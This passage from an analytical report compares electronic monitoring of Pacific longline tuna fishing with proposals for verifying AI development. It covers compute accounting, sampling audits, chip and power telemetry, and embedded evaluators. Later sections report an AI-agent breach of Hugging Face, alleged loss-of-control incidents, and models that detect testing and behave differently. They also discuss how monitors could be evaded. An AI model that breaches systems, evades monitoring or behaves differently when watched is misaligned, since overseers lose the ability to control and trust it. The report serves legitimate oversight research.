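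Members would have to send the extracted data to the commission's staff within 120 days of a vessel unloading. Some longliners stay at sea for months, and one vessel in a recent study travelled for 148 days without calling at a port. If its drive came ashore only at the end of that trip, the commission might receive data from the first hauls nearly nine months after the crew made them. That is soon enough for stock assessments but too late to close an area where the fleet is killing turtles.

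The rules may also cost small island states more per boat than countries with large fleets. According to the American draft, the burden should not be disproportionate, because every member with these longliners must increase coverage. But if a review centre costs $200,000 a year to run, a country with five longliners would pay $40,000 a boat, and one with 200 would pay $1,000. Countries could reduce the difference by sharing a centre, which the draft allows. The draft also promises training and technical help but gives no figure for funding.

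### Who reviews and who holds the records

Chinese Taipei, as Taiwan is known in the commission, argued that vessels should carry systems governed by their flag state, because a flag state responsible for a vessel's compliance needs control of the system that monitors it. The United States added similar wording, in brackets to show that members had not agreed on it. Under it, vessels would join through a national or shared programme that their flag state "governed or endorsed", even when they fished in another country's waters.

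If the flag state reviewed the footage, a vessel that visits four countries would not have to satisfy four review centres, and the footage would go to the authority that can prosecute offences on the high seas. But the flag state would be checking its own fleet, and a coastal state would have to rely on a foreign government's reviewers to learn what happened in its own waters. The coastal state could still write its own camera rules into its licences, but the owner might then have to send the same footage to both governments unless they recognised each other's reviews.

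As an alternative, the 17 members of the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA), which include Australia and New Zealand, put their own camera standards before the commission in 2022. In September, WCPFC (2026) drew on them in suggesting updates to the commission's interim standards. A shared programme built on the FFA standards could review foreign boats that fish in several members' waters. Under the bracketed wording, however, the programme would count towards a foreign boat's requirement only if the flag state endorsed it.

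An older rule shows what can happen when each flag state judges its own fleet. Since 2009 the WCPFC has prohibited longliners from transferring their catch to other ships on the high seas unless a member decides that unloading in port is impracticable. The commission was due to adopt guidelines by 2012 on what counts as impracticable, but it never has, so each member decides for its own vessels. Media OutReach Newswire's *Tuna fleets keep crews at sea ahead of Vanuatu meeting* (2026) reports that the Marshall Islands Marine Resources Authority and the tracking company Starboard Maritime Intelligence studied 1,644 transfers. In 41 per cent of those they could compare, a suitable port was at least as close as the cargo ship.

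The Marshall Islands has a stake in the result, because vessels that unload at its port of Majuro bring in business. Distance is also only part of the cost of a port call, which may include fees and lost fishing days. Even so, 41 per cent is a large share for an exception meant for cases where using a port is impracticable. If members were as lenient in deciding which camera failures to excuse or which hauls to review, practice could depart from the rules in the same way.

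Transfers at sea also weaken the camera system. Cargo ships mix fish from several boats, so dock staff cannot compare one boat's landings with its footage. Boats that transfer their catch at sea also pass fewer inspectors who might notice a broken camera.

Members asked the commission's working group on electronic monitoring to design an audit based on the one for observer programmes (WCPFC, 2025). In 2026, according to WCPFC, the group changed the plan from checking individual devices to authorising national and shared programmes, and put more emphasis on how those programmes check the quality of their work. This is practical for a small staff that could not inspect hundreds of vessels, but a programme can have good written procedures and still employ reviewers who overlook offences. In June the group discussed options for independent review of the data (WCPFC, *Chair's Summary Report*,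 2026).

Independent reviewers could check a flag state's work by reviewing a sample of it. If the flag state's staff reviewed 4,000 hauls, an outside team might watch footage of 200 of them without seeing the first results. If the team counted 100 discarded sharks in those hauls and the flag state had recorded 60, the commission would have reason to look further. The flag state could keep the original footage and still allow this check.

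Members also disagree less about confidentiality than about control. Taiwan asked that camera records be protected much like observer reports, which the commission does not publish, and the draft accommodates this. It requires members to submit data but gives no member a general right to watch another's video. If a coastal state suspected an offence, it could send any evidence it had to the flag state and ask it to investigate. A committee would check whether flag states followed up such requests. The draft would also treat failing to provide complete and accurate camera data as a serious violation.

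Campaign groups mostly want more coverage, but they differ on the means. ISSF calls for 100 per cent coverage by observers, cameras or both. PINA's *Sharks Pacific calls for 100 percent observer coverage* (2026) reports a similar target from a conservation group that wants stronger enforcement. Earth Island Institute, which campaigns to protect dolphins, asked for 20 per cent as a first step, through observers or cameras that meet the commission's standards, and for a formal programme with audits. In PINA's *Earth Island Institute urges WCPFC to require 20 percent observer coverage* (2026), the group warns against treating low reported numbers of interactions with dolphins and other cetaceans as evidence of little harm when independent monitoring is inadequate.

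### The December 2026 meeting

Before the annual meeting in Port Vila, Vanuatu, the commission's scientific and compliance committees both supported more monitoring of longliners (Ligaiula, *WCPFC urged to strengthen monitoring of fishing impacts on marine species*, 2026). At the meeting, members adopted a target level for the bigeye stock but not the full procedure for managing it (PINA, *WCPFC23 closes with progress on bigeye tuna and interim arrangements*, 2026). They also agreed on a management procedure for Pacific bluefin and interim measures for South Pacific albacore (PINA, *Vanuatu urges WCPFC members to resolve outstanding tuna management issues*, 2026).

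It is unconfirmed whether members adopted the American camera programme. The draft set a provisional start date of 1 January 2027, a year before the first coverage deadline. If members did not adopt the programme, the general 5 per cent minimum remains, and cameras will spread mainly where a government such as Fiji's pays for them or a fleet wants the extra bigeye.

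## What the fisheries record shows for automated monitoring of AI development

The Pacific tuna commission took more than ten years to agree on standards for camera records, and its members still disagree over how far each government should judge its own fleet. Governments that agreed to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would face similar problems. A single government trying to check the companies building advanced AI would face many of the other problems in the fisheries record.

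Developers make an AI model by running a training program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The program produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Researchers have proposed automatically recording parts of this work and checking the records against the developer's reports. Cameras on longliners do something similar, but the comparison is an inference because none of the fisheries studies set out to test it.

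### What a monitor would have to check

A rule might cap the computing power used in one training run, restrict the training data or what the model may do, or require certain tests before release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, argues that much of the checking is the same whatever the rule. The verifier has to identify the models, data and code the developer used, and can then run whatever tests the rule requires.

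Baker and colleagues divide monitoring into two tasks, confirming that the computing a developer declares is what the developer says it is, and confirming that there is no undeclared large-scale computing. Fisheries managers have the same two tasks, since they must check the logbook and also look for hauls that were never logged. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which leaves small users alone, much as Australia exempted boats that fished few days.

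Verifying compliance with a rule does not make the rule effective. If a government caps training runs at a certain size and a smaller model turns out to be dangerous, the verifier will have confirmed compliance without reducing the risk. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of effective rules as a separate problem.

### What exists in late 2026

Most of the available information about AI development comes from the developers. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, a company that runs its own safety tests both creates its technology and is the main assessor of it. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but as signed it did not require an outside audit. In late 2026 the state sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general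 alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In one of them, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and does not name a common auditor or a method of testing.

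Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture first. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

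In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics told NPR that the agreements fall well short of this (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), considers the assessors credible but agrees that the company has not met Altman's pledge.

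These evaluators are more like fisheries observers than cameras, because they can question people. Their coverage is also low, since six people cannot watch everything a large developer does in four months. The Nature Conservancy's *Catalyzing the Growth of Electronic Monitoring in Fisheries* (2020) describes the same problem with fisheries observers.

Automated monitoring of large training runs exists mainly in proposals and laboratory tests. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The last column gives the closest equivalent in fishing.

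| Layer | What it would supply | Main weakness | Equivalent in fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Logs of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing | Sealed control box |
| Taps on the network between chips | A copy of the data the chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Cameras over the deck |
| Sensors such as power meters | An estimate of the total computing done | Analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers | Winch and drum sensors |
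| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are | Deckhands who report a skipper |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie without detection | Officers who question the crew |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without cooperation | Hard for other countries to check | Patrols at sea |

The layers that rely on people could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Their paper had not been peer reviewed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise judge that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of development.

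### The developer's report as a logbook

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should test the developer's specific safety claims, trying to disprove them as well as prove them. Audit review follows the same logic.

The best fisheries evidence for this design is that Australian tuna skippers logged more turtles, seabirds and discards after 2015. This evidence is only moderately strong because the study had no comparison group. In Palau, longliners that carried cameras without audits or feedback reported much the same as boats without cameras. For AI, this suggests that requiring developers to keep records will do little by itself, and that they would report more fully if they knew somebody would check a random part of each report and send them the result.

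The record also shows that an audit needs items defined in advance and reports that are already fairly accurate. Skippers improved most on the items that the regulator had told them it would check, so a general duty to report "serious" incidents would probably produce patchier records than a list of defined events. If AI developers' reports were as poor as the longline logbooks in Micronesia, a verifier would need its own measurements from the start.

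Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, which is like checking a boat's catch only at the dock. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and that use leaves no trace in the finished product, just as fish discarded at sea leave no trace in the landed catch.

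### Recording everything and checking a sample

A verifier could require a data centre to keep a register of everything its chips do, and then re-run a sample of the entries to check the declared results. Scher and Thiergart call the register "compute accounting". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture all the traffic in and out of a data centre, so that a separate group of computers could later replay the inputs and check the outputs.

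Sampling may work better for AI development than for fishing, because a large training run fills many entries in a register, while a turtle appears in only one haul. Suppose a register has 1,000 equal entries, and the operator has declared the 50 from a forbidden run as something else. The table gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one false entry.

| Entries re-run out of 1,000 | 1 false entry | 50 false entries |
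|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 93% |
| 100 | 10% | over 99% |

Even if re-running exposed a false entry only half the time, a sample of 100 would still have about a 93 per cent chance of finding the forbidden run. This is arithmetic, so it applies equally to chips and hauls, provided that the verifier chooses the sample at random and the register is complete. The evidence that a small sample also changes behaviour is weaker and comes from Australia.

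The favourable result does not apply to single events. A skipped safety test or an agent leaving its test environment may appear in only one log entry, and a 10 per cent sample would miss that entry nine times out of ten, as it would the capture of a rare turtle. Enforcing rules about single events therefore requires checking every record, or using software to narrow down which records to check.

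Re-running also needs equipment. If a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, a verifier would need 1,000 similar chips to repeat a tenth of the work in the same time. Those chips would have to be in a place where both sides trust that the developer's secrets won't leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Nothing in the fisheries record makes this easier, because a reviewer can watch a haul on an ordinary computer.

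### Software as the first reader

Review has held back fishing cameras more than recording has. Pew Charitable Trusts' *On International Open Data Day, Experts Share How the Future of Seafood* (2022) blames their slow spread largely on the cost and time of watching video. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had the same difficulty with computer records. They had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

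Fish-counting software did worst on species that were scarce in its training or test video, and on boats that had supplied no training video. Software that monitors AI development likewise needs a separate test for each kind of event it has to find, using records from a developer whose data it was not trained on. This part of the comparison is strong because rare events pose the same statistical problem in both fields.

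Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million sessions of work, 20 of which contain a serious breach. Software with the recall and false alarm rate of the turtle example would flag 18 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. If each took ten minutes to check, one person could review them all in about four weeks.

The fisheries record provides only weak evidence on how much time software saves, and none on monitors that share the faults of the systems they monitor. That problem doesn't arise when software counts fish, but it could when a developer uses one of its AI models to monitor another. This arrangement needs checks like METR's assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

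### When records are missing

No fisheries programme described earlier assumes the worst when footage is missing, and on the US West Coast the agency accepts the skipper's own figure. The case for counting a gap against the operator therefore rests more on reasoning about incentives than on results. Baker and colleagues cite a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors may presume that a state has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate. They add that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

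Fisheries managers hesitate to act on gaps in camera footage because most are accidents, and because they cannot tell how much fish an unfilmed haul contained. The amount hidden is easier to limit with chips, since a chip can do only so much work in an hour. Suppose again that a data centre has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and that the rules forbid any training run above 5 million. If faults leave 4 per cent of the record blank, the operator cannot account for 864,000 chip-hours, which is too little for a forbidden run. The verifier can let this pass without deciding whether the gaps were accidental, as long as it adds them up across all of the operator's data centres and over time. An operator whose gaps totalled 6 million chip-hours would have to explain them.

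On the West Coast, a fishing boat with repeated monitoring failures goes back to carrying an observer. Similarly, a data centre with repeated gaps in its monitoring could have to accept resident inspectors. Fisheries regulators have applied such rules for years, but nobody has measured how much they reduce deliberate gaps.

### Who holds the records

Fishers fear that footage will reveal their fishing grounds. AI developers have more to lose, because a thief who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. Baker and colleagues therefore consider only methods that could keep models, data and code confidential.

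Under the American arrangement for fishing video, the agency copies only what it uses. An AI verifier could work the same way on a secured site, taking away its findings and leaving the raw records there. The fisheries programmes show that this division works in law and in daily administration. They provide little evidence about resistance to theft, because foreign intelligence services have little interest in fishing video.

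Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the reviewers, as the campaigners in New Zealand complained. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. But Apollo kept the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, and considers this essential. A published list of what evaluators asked for and did not get would let outsiders judge the review without seeing any secrets.

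Monitoring AI development across countries would raise the same flag-state problem as in Pacific fisheries. If each government reviewed only its own developers, the others would have to trust it, and Pacific governments have granted exceptions for transfers at sea generously where the rules left the decision to them. An outside team could re-check a sample of each government's reviews, as one could for tuna fishing, but so far it would have little to check. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither side has explained how this will work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published the same month, draws on past cooperation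 to examine what the two countries could and could not verify together.

### Who pays the reviewer, and who can leave

Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

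American boat owners also choose and pay the companies that review their footage. We found no published study testing whether this makes reviewers more lenient, so the fisheries record supports caution but not a firm conclusion. US fisheries offer two remedies. On the West Coast, a second reviewer checks the first one's work. In Alaska, pollock trawlers pay a fee of 0.12 per cent of the value of their catch, and the regulator spends the money. At that rate, an AI developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would pay $12 million a year and would not choose its reviewer.

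The evidence on voluntary schemes is stronger and less encouraging. Four of the first six Danish boats with cameras left the scheme when the extra quota shrank, and the boats that discarded the most had never joined. AI developers who accept evaluators under political pressure may also lose interest when the pressure eases. *Leading Practices in the Collection and Use of E-Data in Fisheries Governance* (2026) concludes that electronic data can significantly improve compliance and help prosecutors when suitable laws and institutions support it, but the White House accord provides no such laws or institutions.

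### Computation has no visible catch

A trained person can usually identify a fish from footage of it crossing the rail. A chip training a new model performs much the same kind of arithmetic as one answering users' questions, and the difference isn't visible. This is the most basic difference between the two fields, so high accuracy in identifying retained tuna doesn't show how well a verifier could recognise a training run.

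Different kinds of computing work may leave different physical traces. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current that one modern Nvidia chip draws. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether a power meter could reveal undeclared training in a whole facility, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests whether readings from the chips themselves could reveal it even when the operator tries to deceive the verifier. This work is at the stage fishing cameras had reached around 2006, when Australian officials were checking that sensors could detect fishing at all. A state that wanted to hide a training run would also have far more money and skill than a skipper. Scher and Thiergart think identifying work from power use alone is likely to be difficult, but more feasible if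 the verifier can briefly see the code and so obtain correctly labelled examples.

They find it more promising to limit what the hardware can do. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast connections to one another and only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for sending text answers to users, but not for taking part efficiently in a large training run spread over many such groups. Fisheries have long used rules of this kind, such as limits on the number of dredges a scallop boat may tow. An inspector who can confirm the limit in port has less need to watch every haul.

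### Counting chips in place of landings

Dock staff can weigh the fish that a crew keeps, but there is no equivalent check on a training run. The finished model does not reliably show how much computing went into it, and the developer may never release it.

The nearest substitute is a count of the chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could track the chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. They say this could begin at once if governments allowed access. From the number of chips and the hours they ran, a verifier can calculate the most computation they could have done and compare it with the total in the operator's register.

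This is a weaker check than a landing, because it shows how much computing could be done, not how much was done. It also depends on finding all the chips. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, diverted Nvidia chips to China. A rule of 16 November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Like a vessel monitoring system, such a rule can help show who is active and where, but not what they are doing. Still, large data centres are fewer than fishing boats and much harder to move, so a verifier could afford to monitor all of them continuously, which few fisheries can do with their boats.

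### Copies of the weights

A fisheries official who discovers an illegal catch three months late can still fine the owner and deduct the fish from next year's quota. If a forbidden AI model is discovered that late, its developer may already have copied the weights to another site, and the harm may be irreversible. Fisheries can therefore accept delays while hard drives are mailed and footage waits for review. Such delays would be unacceptable for the most serious AI rules, though they might be acceptable for yearly reports.

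Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and then monitoring it closely. The data centre's boundary would become the place to monitor, like the chute on a trawler with a single exit for discards. This approach works only if the security is in place before training ends. A verifier would also need to check the register while a run is under way. Alaska's managers use camera counts during the season, but most fisheries programmes were not designed to produce results quickly, so they provide little evidence that such continuous checks are practical.

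### When the monitored system is itself capable

On a fishing boat, only the crew knows about the cameras, but an AI model may itself be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently, which Apollo lists among the limits of outside testing. This resembles the observer effect, which fisheries addressed by recording every trip. It is a reason to examine records of a model's ordinary work as well as formal tests, and to choose the sample afterwards. The comparison ends there, because no fishery has had to monitor something whose abilities grow from year to year.

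Scher and Thiergart list highly capable AI and more efficient training methods among the core difficulties of verification. A mutually trusted AI could in theory inspect another developer's model and reveal only whether it complied, but they say this depends on favourable developments in the technology. A more cautious approach is to put the recording equipment outside the monitored system's reach. Baker and colleagues' external taps and sensors would run on separate hardware that both sides had vetted, and interviews with staff do not depend on the model. Australia did this in a modest way when it encrypted the footage and gave the crew no key.
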